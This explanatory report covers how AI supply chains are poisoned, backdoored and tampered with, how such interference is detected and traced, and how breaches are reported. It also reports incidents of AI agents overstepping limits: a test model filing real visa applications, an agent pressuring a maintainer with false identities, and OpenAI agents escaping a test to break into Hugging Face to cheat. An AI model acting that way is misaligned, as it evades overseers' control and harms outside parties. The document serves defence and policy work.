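# Breach reporting and information-sharing for attacks on AI supply chains

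## What an AI supply chain is and how it can be attacked

An AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, hardware and outside services used to build and run an AI system. Few organisations make all of these themselves. Most get the model from one supplier, the code that runs it from several others and the machines from another, so an adversary who tampers with one part can reach everyone who builds on it. Interference means deliberate, unauthorised tampering with any part of the chain, or theft from it.

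Whoever first notices tampering usually has information that others need. Other organisations may be running the same file. A public authority may be able to warn them or recognise that separate complaints have the same cause. People whose data leaked will want to protect themselves. Breach reporting and information-sharing get this information to all three groups. The law requires some of this disclosure, and the rest depends on companies' willingness to share.

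### One hospital assistant and its suppliers

A hospital that wants an assistant to summarise patient records and draft letters may not be free to use a commercial chatbot. Lausanne University Hospital tested only openly available models because regulations kept patient data away from outside services, according to *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*. Hospitals in this position usually turn to an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Belgian university hospital, chose this option. According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, it bought a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, enough to run the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and connected its applications to Epic, the commercial records system its staff already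 used.

Hosting the model in the building keeps the records away from a cloud company, but the hospital still depends on many other suppliers. The layers in the table below come from *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a 2025 Australian guide that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries helped to issue. The entries apply those layers to a hospital of this kind.

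| Layer | In the hospital's assistant | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text and documents behind the base model; the hospital's own notes, if it trains the model further | Website owners, data sellers, hospital staff |
| Model | The downloaded file of weights | The developer, or a stranger who altered a copy and uploaded it again |
| Software | Libraries that load and run the model; the application inside the records system | Open-source volunteers, software firms |
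| Infrastructure | Storage, networks and access controls | The hospital's IT department, hosting companies |
| Hardware | The server and its processors, with their drivers and firmware | Chip and server makers |
| Third-party services | The records-system vendor; a contractor who tunes or maintains the assistant | Those firms and, behind them, their own suppliers |

### What an attacker can do at each layer

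Data poisoning is the placing of material in training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) points out that an attacker can do this without a break-in, by posting the material on web pages and waiting for the programs that gather training text to collect it. The attacker can lower the general quality of the model's answers or make it give a chosen response when the input has a chosen feature. A poisoned model used in a hospital, for example, might give bad advice about one particular drug. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners state that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but they name no victim, and it is hard to judge from their guide how common the practice is.

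The best-known attack at the model layer is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attacker can download a reputable model, train it a little further on poisoned examples and upload the result under a plausible name. A hospital assistant built on that model might work normally until a referral letter contains an odd phrase, then leave the patient's allergies out of its summary. Anyone who knows the phrase could cause this omission by getting a letter containing it into the hospital's system.

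An attacker can also use the same file to attack the computer that loads it, leaving the model's answers unchanged. To distribute a model, its developer has to pack the weights and associated parts into a portable file, a step called serialisation. Some file formats can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when a user loads the file. An attacker who adds malicious code to such a file gains access to the hospital's server without changing any weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security firm JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. That is fewer than one in 2,500, but the count excludes backdoors, which sit in the weights and contain no code to find. Formats that hold only weights prevent most attacks of this kind, and New Zealand's NCSC sees few drawbacks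 to using them. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not look, and have another program reassemble the pieces later.

Attackers can also use older methods against the software in the supply chain. An attacker may publish a package under a name that programmers will mistake for a popular one (typosquatting), or take over the genuine package and put malicious code in its next release. In 2024, users of one AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware along with it. That attacker wanted computing power, but someone with the same access could have stolen passwords and access tokens.

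In the infrastructure layer, model weights are stored between stages of work, which different teams often handle. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of misconfigured storage permissions that let an insider alter a model, so that every application built on it uses the altered version. The same permissions would let the insider copy the model. Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, but if the hospital has trained its copy further on patient notes, a thief may be able to extract parts of those notes or establish whether a particular person's record was among them. A company that keeps its weights secret loses control of its product altogether if they are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

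The allied guide covers the last two layers in less detail. AI processors come with their own drivers and firmware, and an attacker who alters these works beneath the operating system and most of its security tools. The other hardware risks resemble those of any server. A third-party provider can pass on a compromise from its own suppliers or from another customer on shared machines, so an attacker can reach many clients through one weak firm. A client and its provider may also each assume that the other is watching for attacks.

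### What differs from ordinary software

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who secures ordinary software, but the familiar methods don't work at the model layer. A programmer who distrusts a package can open it and, with patience, find the line that sends passwords to an attacker. Altered weights can't be inspected this way, because what a model has learned is spread over an enormous number of weighted connections, and no single one means anything to a reader. Changing a few weights may have no visible effect, while changing a few more may sharply alter the model's behaviour.

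This weakens two standard tools. One is the checksum, a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. It shows that the hospital received the file the publisher posted. If the tampering took place before publication, the checksum matches perfectly. The other is the bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software, and lately an AI version that also lists data and models. Trend Micro considers the software version, like the automatic analysis of code, ill-suited to finding backdoors. It is easy to see why: a list of ingredients will include a poisoned ingredient under its proper name. (The list is still valuable after the discovery, when someone has to work out which systems contain it.)

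A backdoored model behaves well unless its trigger is present, so it may pass all of the hospital's acceptance tests. Months can pass between the day the hospital downloads the model and the day anybody is harmed, and it is not obvious on which of those days the breach happened. This matters a good deal for any rule that sets a deadline counted from the breach.

Finally, models can be built from other models. The hospital may tune the downloaded model on its own notes and give the result to a sister hospital, which renames it. A flaw in the original may carry over to the renamed model, but how reliably this happens is less clear than warnings suggest. The Coalition for Secure AI describes tampering spreading to downstream applications but reports no experiment on it. New Zealand's NCSC says that further training, pruning and compression can disrupt hidden malware and reduce some poisoning,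 though they often make the model perform worse. If a model turns out to be flawed, any model derived from it is therefore suspect, but only testing the derived model can show whether it has the flaw.

### Misuse and control incidents

Many problems with AI systems don't involve anyone tampering with them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts incidents by whether the AI is the object or the subject. The AI is the object when someone attacks it, and the slides' examples include data poisoning, model theft and supply chain compromise. The AI is the subject when its use or failure causes harm. If a criminal gets an uncompromised model to help plan a crime, the incident belongs in the second group.

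The line between misuse and a security incident is not clear. McGregor, in slides for NIST on recording AI incidents, treats misuse as a security incident if the request is one that a hosted model is not supposed to serve, which would include most jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions). For the supply chain, a more useful test is whether the system changes for the next user. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged for everyone else, but planting hostile instructions in a reference document that the assistant consults changes the system, because the document is part of the data it runs on. The next doctor to ask a question will encounter those instructions too.

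Control incidents are a newer category. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves through software tools. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break or undermine the stated or implied limits its operator set to confine the task or keep humans in oversight. The definition applies even if the incident affects no one outside. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

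*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had a model under test fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, and the department processed none of them. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department reported no compromise of its own systems.

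The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is the AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a system or its information. An event can be both, as when an uninstructed agent breaks into somebody else's computer, and this overlap can also occur inside the supply chain. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that one of them tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Under the agencies' definition this was already a control incident, because the agent had acted. For the people who install that project's code it was a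 near miss, an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the effect on those people would have been much the same whether or not a human had intended it.

"Uninstructed" in the definition means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. The agencies therefore treat the acts of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, and do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. The co-founder of a security company, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind spot. The exclusion is reasonable, because a company whose agent improvised has to fix its training and controls, while a company with a backdoored model has to find out who tampered with it. But a hospital that sees its assistant sending records to an unknown address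 cannot tell at first whether the agent improvised, obeyed a planted instruction or responded to a backdoor trigger. It may have to tell people about the incident well before it knows the cause, and therefore the category.

### Reporting, notification, sharing and public disclosure

Suppose the cause is a backdoor in the downloaded model, and several hundred patients' records have been sent outside the hospital. The hospital now has four things to do with what it knows.

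Reporting means that the attacked organization tells a public authority about the breach, usually in confidence. The authority will want a timeline, the scale of the loss and an account of which safeguards failed, and it can look for the same pattern elsewhere.

The hospital notifies the patients and the sister hospital that took a copy of the tuned model. Notification goes to the people and organizations affected by an incident. The patients need to know which records leaked and what to do, not the technical detail. The sister hospital needs to know which version of the model to switch off.

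Sharing means voluntarily giving detection data to other companies or to government, so that defenders who may have the same model can find the same interference. In the hospital's case, this data is the checksum of the bad file, the trigger phrase and the address that received the records. Sharing it doesn't require naming any patient, and the hospital can also remain unnamed if an intermediary passes the data on. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes sharing from reporting. It describes sharing as continuous, running in several directions and serving collective learning. Reporting follows an incident, within a set period, and runs from industry to an authority.

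The hospital also tells everyone, which is public disclosure. For an open-weight model, this partly serves as notification, because the publisher may have no list of the people who downloaded the file, let alone those who received a renamed copy from someone else, and a public warning may be the only way to reach them. But attackers can read the warning too, and if it includes the trigger phrase, they learn how to set off the backdoor in every copy still running. The hospital might therefore publish the file's name and checksum at once and, for the time being, share the phrase only with defenders it trusts.

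Official usage is looser than this. The Frontier Model Forum calls a report to an authority a "formal notification", and the October 2026 practices refer to notifying government, so the word "notification" alone does not show who receives the information.

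## How interference is detected and traced to the systems it affects

Nobody can report a breach until someone has found it, so the reach of any reporting rule depends on how well defenders can detect interference. A law may give a hospital three days to report a breach, but the deadline does nothing for patients while a backdoor in its AI assistant goes unnoticed. (When an organisation counts as having discovered a breach is a separate legal question.) Defenders detect some kinds of interference far better than others. Malicious code in a model file leaves evidence they can find, whereas poisoned weights may leave very little, partly because the attacker doesn't need to plant much.

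### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data, for example 0.1%. This looked impractical for large models because they train on so much text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) for the largest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

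The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the text, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text in their training data.

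The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, though, which is a nuisance, and the study did not show that 250 documents can plant anything worse. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, when a developer turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety guardrails or corrupt code.

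A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful backdoor would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear in a normal request on that company's machines. With this trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. This measure overstates the danger to one user on one occasion, but it is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. An odd string of punctuation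 worked less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model.

When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the punctuation trigger and on none without it. This was a single training run, so the exact figure means little. Still, 2,500 is ten times the number of documents used in the gibberish study, and it produced only a weak backdoor, so 250 should not be read as the number needed to create a dangerous one.

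It is also doubtful that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant in all conditions. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), where a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), however, found that with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once an average training batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect held up even among 400,000 clean examples. Oddly, one model learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that in pretraining, when a model first learns from general text, sensitivity to poison varies with model size and with how far training has progressed.

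The attacker must also get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that a comment planted on a web page will be included. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 comments. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

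For a defender, even the higher counts are tiny. Someone who read 10,000 random documents from the 13-billion-parameter model's training text would have had about a 1.6% chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents, assuming ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones.

### Checking the file and the data

The easiest check is the checksum. The hospital can compare it with the one the publisher posted and look it up in a list of files already found to be bad. This lookup produces almost no false alarms, and renaming a file doesn't hide it. But tuning the model or saving it in another format changes the checksum, even if the backdoor is still there. A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file, since only the holder of the publisher's secret key can produce it. Neither the signature nor the publisher's checksum helps if the publisher released the file already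 poisoned.

A file scanner searches the model file for program code, especially commands that don't belong there, such as one that opens a network connection. This is ordinary malware detection, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as part of the first line of defence against tampered code. The company offers this scanning for prominent models in its own catalogue but gives no error rates. A scanner can miss code that the attacker has disguised, and it can't detect poisoned weights.

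Before training, a developer can check data provenance by recording where its text came from, preferring sources it trusts and filtering the rest for signs of poisoning. A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't do this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations that acquire them often can see little or none of the training data.

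Filtering is difficult even for the developer. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that mentioned the file path and the command. A filter would find no fake conversation in it and, when the trigger was a file path, no strange string either. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, but their figures suggest that a weaker filter could still help. When they cut the poison tenfold, the punctuation trigger's success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 0.8% in single runs, so a filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents might have helped a lot. The same filter would fail against the gibberish backdoor if the attacker had planted 2,500 documents, because the 250 that got through would be enough.

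### Testing how the model behaves

A backdoored model can pass a hospital's acceptance tests with no visible loss of quality. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Guessing the trigger is hopeless without some way to narrow the search, because a typical vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly six billion billion four-token phrases. Trigger inversion methods work backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, although it takes a lot of computing. They also warn that today's largest language models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are obsolete. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a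 public competition in which one family of inversion methods recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same share as a program that tried random sentences.

A Microsoft team found a better starting point. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poison. Their scanner works in three steps:

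1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make the model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It picks out phrases that stand out in those fragments.
3. It puts each phrase into ordinary prompts and measures the model's internal response. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make the output almost completely predictable.

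The scanner produces a ranked list of likely triggers and requires no advance knowledge of the phrase or the behaviour. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%), with no false alarms. The models Microsoft used had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These results apply mainly to backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the response varied, as with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a customer who can access a model only through a supplier's service can't use it.

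Triggers defined by meaning rather than fixed wording are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling idea, but the scanner's later steps have little to analyse if the samples contain no trigger. Even knowing what a backdoor made the model do, Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover meaning-based triggers in toy examples but not in more realistic ones. This is a serious gap for the hospital because an attacker could choose "the patient is pregnant" as a trigger, and no odd phrase would ever appear.

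### Reading the weights

Some methods examine the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar's method needs the model from which the suspect was tuned and about five harmless tuned versions of it. The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's to isolate the changes made by tuning. For each token in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly those changes act on that token and compares the result with the harmless versions. The comparison is needed because all tuning tends to strengthen some of the same tokens. The token that stands out most is the candidate.

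One of Khilar's test models gave the correct capital of Peru unless the question began with "Quartz ledger:", when it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates. On two small types of model, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate check for false alarms, an early version flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none.

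Six clean models are too few to estimate a method's false-alarm rate well. A method that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still clear all six about 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to run the method on about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty for standing out on this measure. Recovery fell to zero, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is quick and works best on small models, but degrades badly on large ones. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

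Cryptographers have also proved that, in certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any feasible inspection. Khilar's survey of these proofs includes none for large language models. It also cites a contrary argument that, when attackers can only poison data, an investigator with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger the model could learn from examples. This offers some reassurance about poisoned web pages, but less about a malicious publisher, who can change the weights in any way.

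### Watching the model at work

A defender who doesn't find a backdoor beforehand can still catch it when it acts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights to flag suspicious prompts. In one set of test models, it flagged every prompt that contained the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. Khilar gives detection rates of 56% to 100% for the method. It also misses behaviours that don't occur in the sample of prompts used to set it up. Because the false-alarm rate is per prompt, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 50 false alarms a day at a hospital whose staff send 10,000 prompts daily.

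Hu and colleagues prefer to monitor what the agent does. Whatever triggers the backdoor, their agent has to issue a command, so the operator can keep a list of permitted commands or require a human to approve risky ones. Similarly, the hospital can block connections to any address it hasn't approved, which would stop the assistant from sending out records and leave a log entry for investigators. But if the backdoor only drops an allergy from a summary, the network log will look normal, and a doctor has to notice the omission.

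### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for reporting

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. Its scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These rates are optimistic given the results above. On average, the scanner will flag 9.5 of the backdoored models and about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones, so just under 1% of its flags will be correct.

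Nobody knows how many models are backdoored, so the figure of 10 is an assumption. JFrog's count of malicious code in model files on Hugging Face was about 40 per 100,000. If backdoors were that common, less than 4% of the models the same scanner flagged would actually be backdoored.

A law that required a report for every flag would therefore send the authority about a hundred false reports for each real one. Its staff would have to investigate them all, and the publishers of clean models would come under suspicion. The wording of the duty also matters. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled three test models as backdoored, but it labelled all five clean ones "suspicious". A duty to report suspicion, read literally, would require reports on all eight.

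Testing the flagged models again with a second scanner would remove false alarms if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, about 9 backdoored and 10 clean models would remain, and nearly half of the flags would be right. In practice the mistakes may well be related. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that a model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these like planted triggers, and two scanners could easily flag the same shortcut.

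A candidate trigger is more useful to the hospital than a second score because staff can type in the phrase and see whether the model misbehaves. If the model does so reliably, the hospital has evidence that others can reproduce, though it still may not know whether anyone planted the behaviour.

A scanner's flag is also far more likely to be right when there is already a reason to suspect the model. Suppose the site checks only 100 models tuned from one that is known to have a backdoor, and 10 of them inherited it. The same scanner would produce, on average, 9.5 correct flags and 0.9 false ones, so over 90% would be right. A duty to report on suspicion is therefore reasonable when the suspicion rests on a reproduced trigger, descent from a known bad model or records going to an unknown address. A scanner's flag on an otherwise unremarkable model should lead to more testing before a report.

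### What detection data reveals

Each method produces different data to share. The table lists how another defender could use that data and what sharing it could reveal.

| Method | Detection data | Who can use it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum or signature check | Checksum, file name, publisher's key | Anyone with a copy of the file | The attacker learns that someone has found this copy and can change the file slightly; a competitor may learn which model a company uses |
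| File scan | Malicious code, package names, network addresses | Hosting sites, security teams, antivirus makers | The attacker sees which part to disguise |
| Data provenance check | Poisoned samples, web pages, account names | Developers who train on the same sources | Copycats get a working recipe; competitors learn about data sources and filters |
| Behavioural test | Trigger phrase, test prompts, the model's answers | Anyone who runs the model or one derived from it | Anyone can set off the backdoor in copies still running |
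| Weight analysis | Suspicious tokens, scores, the layers examined | Specialists with the weights and, for some methods, the original model | The attacker can train the next model to avoid the test; a private model's data may reveal how its owner tuned it |
| Monitoring in use | Flagged prompts, commands, network addresses, times | The operator, other customers of the same supplier, network defenders | The attacker may move to another address in future attacks; prompts may contain patient data or business secrets |

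Hiding part of a trigger phrase may not make it safe to publish. Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough. The scanner therefore doesn't have to find the exact phrase, but an attacker could also get a working trigger from a partly redacted warning.

A network address carries less risk and is easy to use. A hospital can search its logs for the address without knowing anything about models. Checksums are nearly as simple, but they reach only exact copies. (Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to keep detection data to themselves.)

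### Tracing everyone who has the model

Once a backdoor is confirmed, investigators need to find the other systems that contain the model. An AI bill of materials is supposed to let them do this by searching a list. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, propose that the list include each model's name, version, identifiers, checksum or similar proof of identity, supplier, original creator and lineage, meaning the models from which it was derived. They propose much the same for datasets, with a download address or a note that the source is private.

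If the hospital downloaded an altered copy that a stranger had uploaded under the original developer's name, a list that gave the creator but not the supplier would identify the wrong party. The checksum shows which version the hospital has.

Lineage records make it possible to trace the model beyond exact copies. Suppose the stranger's file is A, the hospital's tuned version is B, and the sister hospital's renamed copy of B is C. A warning gives the checksum of A. The first hospital finds that checksum in its records, but the sister hospital finds no match unless its list shows that C came from B and B came from A. If the list names only the immediate parent, somebody has to ask the first hospital for the rest. Even with a complete chain, the sister hospital has to test C, preferably with the trigger phrase.

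These records list the ingredients of each system, but the publisher of A has no list of the systems that use it. Each organisation that sees the warning must therefore search its own records or ask its vendors. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that, before anyone agrees on a standard list, contracts and regulations could start by requiring vendors to know what their products contain and to answer customers' questions about it. They acknowledge that customers would have to trust the vendor's word.

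Agreement on what the list should contain is some way off. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published 48 "minimum elements", but these are not mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson consider some too vague to apply consistently. Two common formats for software lists can now describe models and datasets. The largest gap is in the training data, since many leading developers treat its origin as a trade secret. If a poisoned web page turns up, their customers can't tell from a list whether the model was trained on it. Friedman and Leiserson want the list to show such gaps openly, so that customers at least know whom to ask. The list also doesn't record what an agent reads or which outside tools it calls while it runs, so it may not include a poisoned reference document that the agent fetched on a particular day.

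### Why software vulnerability numbers fit poorly

Ordinary software flaws already have a widely used warning system. A flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and its public entry names the product and the affected versions. An administrator's tools can compare the entry with the installed software and suggest the repaired version.

Weights and datasets lack much of what this system depends on. Friedman and Leiserson note that model names aren't unique and that different organisations may shorten or reuse them. Not every model has conventional version numbers, and a dataset that changes constantly may have only a date. Even computing a single checksum can be hard for a very large collection of documents. Software has naming problems too, but its versions usually follow one another in a line, so an entry can list everything before version 2.4 as affected. Tuned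 and merged models branch, and a flaw may be present in one branch and gone from another, with no version number to tell them apart.

It is also less clear what counts as a flaw. Every large model has some inputs that make it behave badly, and natural trojans, which arise in training without an attacker, can look much like planted ones. A useful entry for a backdoored model would need its checksum, its lineage and instructions for testing models derived from it. The test may require the trigger phrase, which the defender might not want in a public database. Finally, a CVE entry usually leads to a patch, but a backdoor may not have one.

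### What withdrawing a model repairs

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off for all customers at once. For an open-weight model, withdrawal means removing the file from the download page. This stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies, including any on other sites. Removal can also make tracing harder if the model's name, checksum and lineage disappear with the file, so the site should keep those details on the page and replace the download with a warning.

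Withdrawing a poisoned dataset has the same limit, since models already trained on it keep what they learned. Evidence is mixed on whether further training can remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat but can't assure the owner that the model is clean. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three further stages of clean training. Khilar restored every weight that the detection method had examined to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time because the method had found a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. The problem may not be permanent, since specialised training has improved removal in some test models without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

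It would be safer for the hospital to discard the tuned model, get a different base model from a source it can verify, and tune that on its own notes. It should keep the old file offline for investigators. If the original file also contained malicious code, deleting the model doesn't clean the server, so the hospital also has to look for other malware and change any passwords the attacker could have reached. These steps don't recover any records already taken from its systems.

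Blocking a network address is sometimes a quicker partial remedy. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the model has learned a fixed address from which the agent fetches its script. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time but can't change the address without altering the model again. If network operators block that address, the attack fails on every machine behind the block, including those running copies that nobody has traced.

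## How long recent incidents took to be found and disclosed

When someone tampers with an AI supply chain, the people at risk may learn of it late because nobody has noticed the tampering, or because someone has noticed and hasn't told them. A reporting deadline mainly shortens the second delay, so it helps to know which delay was longer in real incidents.

The table gives the dates for six incidents. The intrusion at Hugging Face has two rows because two companies discovered it separately. Dates are in 2026 unless another year appears.

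| Incident | Began | Detected | Affected parties told | Authority told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July, by public notice | By 16 July; exact date unknown | 16 July |
| The same intrusion, from OpenAI's side | 8 July, when its agents reached the internet | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; others unknown | Unknown | 21 July |
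| Malicious package published by an Anthropic model | Unknown | Within about an hour by the package index; 24 July by Anthropic | 27 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| LiteLLM package compromise | 24 March | 24 March | 24 March, by public notice | Unknown | 24 March |
| PyTorch dependency compromise | 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | 31 December 2022, by public notice | Unknown | 31 December 2022 |
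| Intrusion at OpenAI | 2023; exact date unknown | By April 2023 | Staff in April 2023; nobody outside | Not told, according to the press | 4 July 2024, by the press |
| Australian Medicare portal (not a supply-chain attack) | June | August | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown |

### Hugging Face's three days

A hospital that wants an open-weight model would probably download it from Hugging Face, so an intruder there might be able to alter files that many organisations use. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. The agents had escaped the test environment and were looking for the answers. Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on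 the test.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI puts the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary. The agents therefore had about 58 hours. (Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' machines.)

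Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the attack as it happened. According to noze, the company didn't give these alerts enough priority or connect them in time. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

The investigation went faster. Hugging Face worked through more than 17,000 events in the attack logs in hours, a job it would have expected to take days, using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it ran on its own servers. It had first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because an investigator's questions about an attack look much like an attacker's.

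Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whether the intruder had reached any customer data. It said that it had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and that its published software packages were clean, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the date of any report to the FBI was still not public at the end of July.

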